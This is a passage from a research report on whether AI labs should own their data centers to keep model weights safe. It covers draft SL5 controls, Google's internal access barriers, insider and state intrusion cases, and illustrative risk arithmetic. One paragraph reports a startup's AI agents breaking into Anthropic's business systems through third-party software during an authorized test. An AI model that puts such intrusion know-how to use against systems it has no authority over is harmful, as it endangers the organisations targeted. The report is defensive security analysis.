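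| Outbound limit | Has no role in it | Could install it | Could install it | The limiter, its setting and nearby cables |
| Construction to ICD 705 | Yes, if agreed before building starts | Only with its landlord's help if it rents | Yes, at a new site | Inspections and final certification |
| Radio shielding | Yes, for the room | Yes, for the racks | Yes, for both | Tests of the finished shielding |
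| Top vetting grade and pairs | Yes, with escorts for its staff | Difficult, because its technicians enter daily | Possible with a small dedicated team | Vetting decisions and one member of each pair |

Every control in the last column depends on the lab having its own people at the site, but the lab doesn't have to own the building and could meet the draft's facility rules in a leased one. It would have more trouble meeting them through a standard cloud contract, which gives the provider most of those controls. If a hyperscaler handed them over to the lab, the arrangement would look more like a leased building run by the lab.

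Neither an owner nor a tenant can yet buy everything the draft requires. Under the draft, accelerators must prevent the host from reading their memory and must resist physical attack. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell still depended on the processor for part of this protection, and they were unsure whether suitable accelerators would be available in time.

### RAND's data center with fewer functions

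RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for buildings that only run finished models. The design aims to reach SL5 by leaving out most of what an ordinary data center does.

The design divides the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can make it send data the other way. But the model's answers have to get out, and an outbound diode can also carry stolen weights, so the parts on either side have to check what passes between them. RAND proposes formally verified protocols for this, meaning that engineers prove mathematically that the protocols meet their specifications.

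In 1979, Nibaldi wanted this kind of proof for a trusted computing base (TCB). Nobody could produce one for a normal cloud platform, which has millions of lines of changing code. Such a proof is more realistic for a small set of parts whose software stays fixed.

In their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young listed the steps a data center performs, then did what they call "aggressive pruning" of steps and features. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefits. Their design has fixed software, no networking and few people on site, and its users accept delays and interruptions.

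Each function that the designers remove can take people out of the TCB for secrecy:

| What the data center does without | Who would no longer need as much trust |
|---|---|
| Ordinary networking | Administrators who log in from elsewhere |
| Regular software updates | Driver and firmware authors, once the lab has checked the installed version |
| Constant availability | On-call engineers with emergency access |
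| General-purpose features | Authors of the software that the designers left out |
| Frequent deliveries and repairs | Many technicians, couriers and vendor engineers |

The strictest designs remove these people from the trusted computing base (TCB) whether the lab, a landlord or a government owns the building. Buying an ordinary data center mostly replaces them with the lab's own staff. The chip makers and the site that trained the model stay in the TCB in both cases.

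RAND acknowledges that the design's restrictions on connections, software and physical access limit general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Because the software is fixed, a flaw discovered later also stays until someone replaces the software through a slow, guarded process. RAND says builders could start today with proven technology, which is more optimistic than its 2024 view of SL5, though only for a narrow kind of work.

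### Unsettled questions about vetting and links

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top-priority state operation. Their scheme uses a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. It adds interviews with candidates and their references for the highest grades, and repeats the screening for the top grade every 13 months. But investigators may use only sources that private companies can lawfully access, so a spy with a well-prepared false history might pass.

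The Task Force's later text describes two ways to vet people. Labs could enter a formal partnership with the government, which would investigate and approve people itself. This would give the strongest assurance but might need new laws. Otherwise, labs could use the private scheme, preferably with information from the government. Gekker and colleagues also list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as an area where labs and governments need to cooperate. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further and argue that the US government should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility.

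Buying the building would not solve this problem. A hyperscaler that already works on classified systems may have more people with government clearances than the lab does. Labs also employ many foreign researchers, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled what counts as equivalent screening for them. Just Security suggests adopting the technology control plans that other companies have long used to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring that the top grades call for, whoever employs the staff.

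The other major uncertainty is whether any long-distance link is safe from a top state attacker. For links between sites on the protected network, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure this is enough to let enclaves exchange data over a network.

If it isn't, a lab could not train one model across several campuses in the usual way, because the sites need to exchange updates constantly. The draft suggests, as speculation, synchronizing the sites once a day with drives carried between them. Otherwise the lab would need one site large enough for the whole run, which would favor whoever could buy or lease one.

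### Why these features are hard to add later

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for a new data center with security "baked in from the ground up". Some parts of the SL5 draft don't require a new data center. A lab can install outbound limiters or change its entry rules in one that is already running, and it can start vetting people at any time.

The shielding is much harder. It works only if the barrier has no gaps, and a hall full of accelerators has hundreds of power cables, cooling pipes and air ducts passing through its walls. Each opening needs a filter or a special fitting, because a single unfiltered cable can carry signals out like an antenna. To shield a finished hall, the builders would have to shut down the machines, move many of them, and reroute pipes and cables around walls that weren't designed to be sealed. They would also need floor space for the extra equipment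 and cooling that fits the shielded racks.

Other problems are hard or impossible to fix after construction. If the original contractors didn't screen their workers or record what went into the walls, the lab can't go back and supervise them, as the United States found with its Moscow embassy. If two halls share a cooling plant, separating them may mean building another. Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide how much separation shared power, cooling and fire suppression need, so even a lab designing a building now has to guess.

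As with the choice of builders, a tenant who joins the planning early is better placed than a lab that buys a finished building. Accelerators have the longest lead time. Their makers have to build the security features into a chip before they finalize its design, so a lab that wants those features in 2029 has to start negotiating years earlier, wherever it plans to install the chips.

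## AI developers that already own their data centers

Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX develop large AI models and run their own large data centers. Google DeepMind, the lab behind Gemini, is part of Google, and xAI, which develops Grok, is part of SpaceX. When these labs use their own company's machines, they don't have to trust a separate cloud operator. But Google, Meta and Microsoft also rent computing from other companies, and SpaceX rents out some of its own to competitors.

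### How Google builds its machines

According to security documents Google last updated in 2024 and 2025, the company designs its own data centers, server boards and networking equipment, and vets the companies that supply the components. It also designs Titan, a security chip used in servers and other devices. Titan lets Google distinguish its own equipment from substitutes and helps confirm that each server has started the intended software.

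Each server has a cryptographic identity that Google can tie to its hardware and the software it loaded. Only servers running the intended software and firmware can get the credentials they need to communicate on Google's production network. A server with altered firmware should not get these credentials, and Google would then repair or remove it.

A lab that buys standard servers gets whatever parts the maker chose. Google says designing its own components lets it leave out unnecessary ones that could introduce vulnerabilities.

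Google also plans for attackers who are already on the data center floor. It removes or disables exposed ports, and locks down the remaining ports and the management controllers in firmware. It puts some racks in locked enclosures with alarms. If a rack's door alarm goes off and a server's case opens, software can stop sensitive work on that server, wipe its data and disconnect the rack from the network.

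Google concludes that an attacker who gets physical access to a machine can't extract any data, but the defense works only if the sensors detect the intrusion and the software interprets it correctly. Technicians also have to open servers for repairs, so an attacker with a genuine repair order may look no different from an honest employee.

### Which outside parties remain

The table shows whom Google DeepMind still has to trust when it uses Google's own data centers.

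| Outside party | Does it remain? |
|---|---|
| Separate cloud operator | No, Google's staff do this work |
| Competitor's executives | No, they have no authority over Google's administrators |
| Server designer | No for the boards, but other companies supply components |
| Accelerator designer | No for TPUs, yes for NVIDIA's chips |
| Foundry and memory makers | Yes |
| Builders, utilities and fiber carriers | Yes |
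| Cloud customers | Yes, where their software shares Google's infrastructure |

Google designs its own hardware, which removes some parties that a lab would still have to trust if it bought a campus and filled it with standard servers. Another lab couldn't copy this quickly. Google had been developing TPUs for a decade, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), and it still offers NVIDIA's accelerators alongside them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in December 2025 that it intended to buy Intersect, which provides data center and energy infrastructure. The purchase would bring another supplier's staff inside the company.

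A developer that owns its data centers must still trust the people who can enter the server halls. Google encrypts communication between its workloads but exempts some high-performance ones if their traffic stays within a data center's physical security. AI training is a likely candidate for this exemption. If it is exempt, someone who tapped a cable inside the building could read its traffic.

### Google's machines in other buildings

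Google also puts some of its servers in other companies' data centers, where it controls the network connections and adds its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors. These are independent of the facility company's security, so a dishonest guard at the front door can't let someone through Google's checks.

Google will probably rely on more landlords. In its annual report for 2025, which samay58 has posted online, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it expected to sign more finance leases, mainly for data centers. Accountants treat these leases much like purchases, but another party keeps legal title.

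Google has less control over servers it rents than over servers it owns. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, Bloomberg reported in *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). The payments cover about 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to the filing quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. After December 31, 2026, either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

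These servers probably don't have Titan chips, and SpaceX's technicians probably repair them. Gemini's exposure depends on what Google runs on them. If Google uses the GPUs only for its cloud customers' work, Gemini's weights may never be on SpaceX's machines.

Google rents this capacity despite heavy spending of its own. Alphabet's capital expenditure reached $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the level a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). The SpaceX payments are $2.76 billion a quarter, or about 6% of that capital expenditure.

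### Why Microsoft uses other companies' data centers

Microsoft owns one of the world's largest collections of data centers, but it has also used other companies' data centers to develop its own models. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft rented capacity from Nebius, a neocloud, for internal teams creating language models and a consumer AI assistant. Microsoft has reserved its own data centers mainly for paying customers. According to Parameter, Microsoft trained the first models developed under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI work, at a CoreWeave facility in Oregon.

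When accelerators are scarce, giving them to its own researchers leaves Microsoft with fewer to rent to customers. A company that owns data centers can keep its weights on its own machines, but it may earn more by renting those machines out and training elsewhere.

Microsoft has committed to pay Nebius up to about $17.39 billion over five years for dedicated capacity in Vineland, New Jersey, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). BeBeez also lists Microsoft agreements worth about $23 billion with Nscale, including $14 billion for capacity in Texas, and a separate $9.7 billion with IREN. Introl's *Microsoft's $60B Neocloud Bet* puts the total across all such suppliers at about $60 billion.

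Some of this capacity may serve Microsoft's customers rather than its model developers. But when Microsoft trains a model at a neocloud, it must trust that company's technicians, and probably its administrators, much as an independent lab would. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* lists Microsoft and Google among the neoclouds' biggest customers and attributes their renting to physical and supply-chain bottlenecks.

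### Meta's campus in Louisiana

Ownership and control are separate at Meta's largest project, the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Under an arrangement announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the joint venture that holds the property, and Meta owns 20% (Meta, 2025). Development will cost about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and their long-lasting power, cooling and network infrastructure. Servers aren't listed, so Meta presumably supplies them separately.

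Meta leases the whole campus and manages its construction and the property. It can therefore choose the builders and control who enters, even though other investors, including Blue Owl, own most of the campus. If Meta's own staff also administer the servers, Blue Owl's stake adds little risk that the model weights will leak.

The leases initially last only four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the joint venture for a fall in the campus's value, up to a cap. The deal keeps the debt off Meta's books, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), so Meta seems to have chosen it more for financial reasons than for security.

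Meta's cloud contracts affect security more because they bring in outside operators. Meta said in its third-quarter 2025 results that it would meet its computing needs by both building its own infrastructure and contracting with cloud providers. chrisgmartin's *The 2025–2026 Enterprise Era* puts Meta's commitments to CoreWeave alone at about $35 billion through 2032.

According to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, at the end of June 2026 Meta had signed $279 billion of leases that hadn't started yet and had $349.31 billion of other commitments that it couldn't cancel, mostly for outside cloud capacity and technical infrastructure. It added about $68 billion of data center leases in July. By comparison, Meta (2026) expected capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion for the whole year.

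The $349.31 billion combines cloud contracts with equipment purchases, so it doesn't reveal how much of Meta's computing other companies will operate.

### How outsiders become insiders

When a lab and a cloud operator belong to the same company, the operator's staff can still reach the machines. Suppose a lab has 50 people with access to its weights and rents from an operator whose 2,000 engineers and technicians could reach the machines. If the two companies merge, the lab has one fewer party to trust, but the operator's 2,000 staff become insiders and the total number of people with access stays at 2,050.

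When a lab's own company runs the data center, Habryka's scenario of a theft ordered by a rival's executives no longer applies, because a company has no reason to steal its own model. But an employee might still sell the weights or work for a foreign government. Linwei Ding, for example, was a Google engineer when he stole the company's AI trade secrets.

Combining the lab and the cloud operator in one company can also weaken the separation between them. An independent lab has its own employee accounts and can keep its encryption keys and logs away from the operator. In a single company, researchers and cloud engineers may share the same login system, code repository and approval process. Google keeps the identities of its machines, services and employees in one global system. Anyone who can secretly change that system could get into both the cloud and the lab.

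Google's definition of insider risk covers current and former employees, contractors and other business partners who have or had authorized access. A technician with that access counts as an insider even if an agency employs them. This definition is closer to Karnofsky's reading of "insider" than to Habryka's.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols for severe risks from its models. Frontier Risk reports in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the April 2026 version raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Frontier Risk welcomes the higher standard but notes that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

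The highest security level in Google's AI safety framework, level 4, is for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported this about an earlier version of the framework.

### Google's internal walls

The risk from the 2,050 insiders in the example depends on how many of them can reach the weights without anyone else's approval. For its most critical services, such as the ones that manage logins, Google tries to reduce the number of people with this kind of access to nearly zero.

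At Google, an engineer who needs special access has to request it, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The access usually lasts less than a day. For most work, engineers send commands through a "safe proxy" instead of logging in to a server. The proxy accepts only certain commands and requires a second person's approval before running a risky one. Google also requires peer review of the software that runs on these services, so that one programmer can't secretly add code that copies data.

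Google makes one exception to the approval rule. If a failure locks everyone out of the systems, someone can log in alone with emergency keys. Google stores these keys offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything the person does.

Google also sorts workloads into four classes by how much damage they could do: foundational, sensitive, hardened and unhardened. Foundational workloads, such as login management, run only on machines reserved for them. Unhardened workloads, which include untrusted code, run only on development machines. A researcher's flawed experiment might therefore compromise other work on a development machine, but it shouldn't be able to reach the login system.

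It's less clear how well these barriers protect model weights. Google's examples of sensitive data are mostly user and customer data, and a new model's weights are neither. Google also acknowledges that mandatory code review can slow early development, and it lets some experiments without sensitive data run unreviewed. AI researchers run experiments constantly, and if a team wrongly classifies one that uses valuable weights as not sensitive, those weights could end up on the less protected machines.

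Some Google services also need more time to adopt the latest controls. Many have the strictest settings, but in June 2024 Google was still working to make those settings easier for other teams to adopt.

Cloud customers can normally require Google to get their approval before its staff access their data, but Google says its engineers can access the data without approval during an outage. Google logs and audits this access. Some outside companies also help with customer support, so even Google's cloud doesn't rely entirely on Google's own employees.

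Both people in a two-person approval work for Google, so an outside lab that rents from Google still has to trust the company as a whole. Google says its confidential computing helps isolate workloads from its own administrative privileges. DeepMind could use the same protection against Google's cloud staff.

### When an owner rents to competitors

SpaceX has become a major supplier of computing to rival AI labs. Revenue in its AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). That includes revenue from capacity leased to Anthropic and Google and from SpaceX's own businesses, Grok and X.

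Some of this capacity is on the campus where SpaceX trains Grok. Robonomics estimates in *SpaceX* that Google and Anthropic together lease about 205,000 of the 550,000 GPUs at Colossus II, or 37%. The estimate assumes that all the leased GPUs are at Colossus II, but Anthropic's agreements also cover the older Colossus site.

The tenants' weights are the most obviously exposed, because SpaceX runs the machines. But SpaceX also takes a risk, since a rival's engineers may control the operating systems of thousands of servers on its campus. A compromised server can be a starting point for attacks on others, as runZero and Eclypsium found with management controllers. Even if a tenant is honest, a hacker who stole its password could carry out such an attack.

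Tenants also make the campus a more attractive target. A spy who wants Claude's or Gemini's weights now has a reason to recruit a SpaceX technician. If that technician also repairs the servers that train Grok, the spy could get access to Grok as well. SpaceX can reduce this risk by giving tenants separate halls, management networks and repair teams, but it loses some of the savings from sharing them.

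SpaceX also has to check its servers for altered firmware when a tenant leaves. If Google ended its agreement, SpaceX would get back about 110,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, it would have to check about 13,750 servers before using them for Grok. With 90 days' notice, SpaceX would have to check about 150 servers a day to finish by the end of the contract, and it couldn't start on any server until Google stopped using that server.

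## When fewer trusted parties means weaker protection

A lab that moves to its own data center trusts one fewer company but takes over that company's work, such as checking firmware and vetting technicians. Its weights are safer only if its own staff do this work well enough.

### The break-even point

Suppose several parties could each let a thief copy the weights, and a failure by any one of them is enough. If p_i is the chance that party i fails in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

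P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Each term 1 − p_i is the chance that party i has no failure during the year. The symbol Π means the product of these terms, which is the chance that no party fails.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the yearly risk is 1% for a cloud operator and 2% for the lab itself:

P = 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 0.0298, or 2.98%

If the lab leaves the operator, the operator's 1% risk disappears, but the lab's own 2% risk will probably rise because it now has more staff and more systems to protect. Ownership lowers the total risk only if the lab's own risk stays below 2.98%. The lab must therefore run the site more safely than the operator did, adding less than 1% of new risk.

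A new team will probably make more mistakes at first. A yearly risk of 2.98% adds up to 14.0% over five years. If the lab's risk is 4% in its first year as owner and 2% in each of the next four, the five-year total is 11.5%, so the lab still gains. With the later years at 2%, it gains as long as the first-year risk is below about 6.8%. But if its risk settles at 3%, it is slightly worse off every year.

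The lab's 2% in this calculation also doesn't account for how attackers would react to the move. When the lab leaves its cloud operator, a spy agency that wants one particular model will spend the same money on recruiting the lab's new technicians. The lab's risk will then rise even if its security is as good as before.

### When failures share a cause

A lab and its operator may well fail together, although it is convenient to assume that their failures are independent. They might use servers with the same flawed firmware, for example, or a thief might steal a lab engineer's password and use it at both companies.

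If the operator fails only in years when the lab also fails, the risk that at least one of them fails in a given year is 2%. Leaving the operator then doesn't reduce that risk, because a thief could still get the weights from the lab. If the two never fail in the same year, the risk is 3%, and leaving the operator lowers it by one percentage point. If their failures partly overlap, the reduction is between zero and one point.

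Shared causes of failure do far more damage when a thief needs several failures at once. Under the two-person rule for repairs, suppose each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that both are corrupt is 0.01% if the two are independent, but it could be close to 1% if a criminal group that gets one of them hired usually gets both hired.

At a rented site, pairing one person from the provider with one from the lab gives some of this independence. A lab that runs the site alone chooses both people, and the same security team probably vets them. In this case, removing the provider as a trusted party also removes a check on the lab's own staff.

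### Every copy counts

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the number of sites matters as much as who owns them. Suppose a lab serves a model from four rented sites, each with an independent 1% risk of theft per year. Leaving aside the lab's own risk, the chance of a theft from at least one site is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94% per year. If the lab removes the model from one site, that chance falls to 2.97%.

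If the lab builds its own data center and keeps all four rented sites, the total risk rises to 4.90%, assuming the new site also has a 1% risk. Ownership therefore shrinks the trusted computing base (TCB) only for models that the lab keeps off every rented site, such as ones it hasn't released yet.

For a model that the lab later sells through cloud companies, the risk of theft during training is a small part of the total. Suppose the lab trains the model for six months at one rented site and then sells it from four rented sites for 18 months. If each site has a 1% chance of theft per year, the chance of theft over the two years is 6.3%. Training in an owned building that nobody could break into would reduce this only to 5.9%. An early theft may do more harm, though, because a rival would get the model before the lab had earned anything from it.

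The calculation changes if one company runs all four sites. Suppose each site has a 0.5% risk of a local failure, such as a dishonest technician, and the company has a 0.5% risk of a failure that exposes all four sites at once. Each site's total risk is still about 1%.

| Rented sites with a copy | Total yearly risk if the sites are independent | Total yearly risk if half of each site's risk is company-wide |
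|---|---|---|
| Four | 3.94% | 2.48% |
| Three | 2.97% | 1.99% |
| Two | 1.99% | 1.49% |
| One | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The figure in the last column falls by about half a percentage point each time the lab leaves one of the first three sites, and by a full point when it leaves the last one. The lab also has to keep trusting the company until the lab has left all four sites.

### State intrusions at Microsoft

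Company-wide failures do happen. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

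The hackers had stolen a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, the digital passes that show who a user is. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to open essentially any account on the company's business email service without a password.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The company used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It hadn't yet automated key replacement for this system, or even set up an alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.

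The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team had written its own alert, using a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium license. The British victims didn't have this log. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. One of its 46 hypotheses was that an insider took the key when Microsoft created it.

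The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It found that other cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected it. A single risk figure for "cloud operators" would therefore obscure large differences between companies.

A lab that takes over an existing data center along with its staff could also take on a security breach that began before the takeover. In 2020, Microsoft bought a networking company called Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes that the hackers behind the 2023 intrusion had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, and in 2021 the hackers used that account to enter Microsoft's network. Microsoft suspects that the 2021 intrusion led to the one in 2023 but has produced no specific evidence.

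In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, by hackers from a different country. They had accessed highly sensitive corporate email accounts, internal systems and source code repositories.

### Insiders and break-ins at AI developers

AI developers have also had trouble with their own employees. In March 2024, a grand jury indicted Google engineer Linwei Ding on four counts of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The indictment accused him of moving confidential AI information from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China.

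Google both develops AI models and runs a cloud, so this case could count toward either risk in the formula. A lab that rents from Google would count Ding as one of the operator's insiders, while Google DeepMind would count him as a colleague.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into a television in a conference room that executives used. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against an OpenAI engineer. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere showed the engineer, who wasn't authorized to use the room, near it about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

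Police arrested the engineer on October 9. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording private conversations, and the trial starts on January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors say the engineer was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family but haven't charged anyone with espionage. OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

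If the accusation is true, someone the lab had hired about 14 months earlier attacked it from inside its offices. Owning a data center would not have prevented that. The recorder couldn't copy model weights, but executives' conversations might reveal which employees have access to the weights.

Later that month, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software from other companies. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was testing under an Anthropic program that lets outside researchers look for flaws.

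Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems but said it didn't reach the weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data.

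Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for *The Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

A sales system is far removed from the model weights, and Anthropic's account suggests that its own software held up better than its suppliers' did. But a lab that runs a data center needs more supplier software, for example to schedule technicians, issue badges and order spare parts. Each new supplier gives attackers another possible way in, and some of these systems would help control who can enter the server hall.

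### Why these cases don't give reliable rates

None of these cases is a known theft of model weights. The hackers at Microsoft took email, Ding was accused of taking trade secrets, and Cathedral reached business records. The relevant input to the formula is the chance of weight theft, which may be much lower than the chance of email theft because labs guard weights more closely. The chance of weight theft may also be higher than the public record suggests, because copying leaves the originals in place and a careful thief may go unnoticed.

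Even an incident that someone notices may stay secret. The Cyber Safety Review Board says cloud providers don't always disclose flaws that require no action from customers. A private lab may have just as little reason to announce a theft. A company that searches hard for problems and reports what it finds can therefore look less secure than one that does neither.

There is also far too little data to measure such small risks. Even if someone could show that no operator had leaked weights in 20 operator-years, such as four operators over five years, the yearly risk could still be anywhere from zero to about 14% by the usual 95% standard. Showing that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 operator-years without a leak, or 75 years for four operators. The illustration above depends on the difference between 1% and 2%, which is too small to detect with any existing record.

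The threat is also changing too fast for old rates to be useful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence that state-associated groups are using AI tools in cyberattacks. Cathedral was months old when its agents got into Anthropic's systems. Personal estimates, such as Habryka's 6% chance that a cloud company decides to attempt a theft within a year, are guesses too, though they help make an argument precise.

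### The case for large operators

Large operators have spent years defending themselves against states. Google has linked the group behind the 2023 Microsoft intrusion to a 2009 campaign that hit Google and dozens of other companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that after such attacks, all the major cloud providers except Microsoft had worked on protecting their systems against stolen keys. A lab that opens its first data center has no experience defending one, and it can't quickly copy designs like Google's custom servers.

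An operator also has enough staff to keep specialists on duty day and night, and it can use what it learns from one customer to protect the rest. After the State Department's warning, Microsoft identified 21 other organizations that the hackers had reached. A lab that is alone in its own data center has no fellow customers to warn it, so an intruder that its monitoring misses may stay for months.

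### The case for running the site alone

The best argument against large operators is that they attract attacks. The board calls the cloud a high-value target because an attacker who gets into a provider can quickly reach its customers. Hackers who break into an operator to read diplomats' email might then find an AI lab's weights on the same company's systems. A lab in its own data center avoids this risk.

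A lab's systems can also be much simpler than Microsoft's. Microsoft designed its consumer login system more than 20 years before the intrusion, and the flaw that let a consumer key open business accounts arose when the company tried to meet customers' requests for a shared service. A lab that builds a login system for a few hundred employees doesn't need to support old products or millions of outside users, so it can replace its keys every week without risking an outage for anyone else.

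But a lab with one of the world's best models is a high-value target too, wherever it keeps the weights. Leaving the operator protects the lab from the operator and from attacks aimed at other customers, but does much less against a state that wants that lab's model. Against such an attacker, an experienced operator is probably safer than a lab that has just hired hundreds of people, unless the lab's main worry is the operator. The advantage could shift to the lab once it has a settled team and a small number of systems it understands well.

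A lab could also get better evidence than past breaches provide. Before it moves any weights, it could hire one team of testers to attack both its new site and the site it rents, then compare how far they get and how soon anyone notices. The provider would have to agree to tests of its staff and management systems, and many providers would probably refuse. In that case, the lab would learn how well its own staff protect its site but would still have to guess how well the provider protects the rented one.

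## What ownership costs in money, capacity and time

Even a lab that could guard a data center better than a cloud company can has to find the money to build one and wait for it to open. Meanwhile, its competitors can keep training on rented machines.

### The price of a gigawatt

The industry measures AI data centers by the power they draw. One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is roughly the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that servers and network equipment use. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates $41 billion. The table scales up Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown of a 200-megawatt campus.

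| Part | Epoch AI | Van Nieuwerburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $12 billion, with land and utility works | $11 billion |
| Power infrastructure | Included above | $2 billion |
| Chips, servers and networking | $26 billion | $28 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $41 billion |

The two estimates are further apart than they look. The campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate draws one gigawatt including cooling, which leaves about 833 megawatts for the IT equipment. On the same basis, Epoch AI's figure is typically only $30 billion.

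Much of the uncertainty is about chip prices. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a gigawatt of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That assumes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. In October 2026, the research firm Bernstein cut its estimate for such a rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). At the lower price, Foxconn's total would fall to about $41 billion. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt costs $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chip. Vera Rubin is the most expensive option, and OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, is among the cheaper ones.

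### Paying for the shell, the chips or both

A lab that owns only part of a data center needs less money up front. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for one gigawatt.

| What the lab owns | What it must fund | What it still rents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deposits, if any | Building and machines |
| The building only | $12 billion | Machines |
| The machines only | $26 billion | Building |
| Both | $38 billion | Nothing |

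The machines make up two-thirds of the cost, but running the site with its own staff does more for a lab's security than owning them. A lab can do this while leasing both the machines and the building, which gives it most of the control without having to raise $38 billion.

Building a power plant adds a great deal to the cost of a data center. A "powered shell", a finished building without the chips, typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects. The chief executive of Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has put the cost of its data centers, including their gas plants, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt.

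A lab needs to know the yearly cost of owning a data center to compare it with renting. Epoch AI estimates $8.5 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site that a large US cloud company owns and powers from the grid. Most of this pays for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. Electricity is only about $590 million under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and use.

The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It rises to about $13 billion if the lab has to replace them after three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. An owner bears the risk of early replacement, while a lab on a short rental contract can leave when better chips appear.

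### Why a young lab pays more to borrow

Few labs have $38 billion in cash, so they or their suppliers must borrow. Lenders are repaid over several years, so they have to judge whether the lab will still be able to pay by then. Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced $50 billion of data centers in November 2025. Its revenue was growing very quickly, but lenders had little evidence of how the company would cope with a recession or a stronger competitor.

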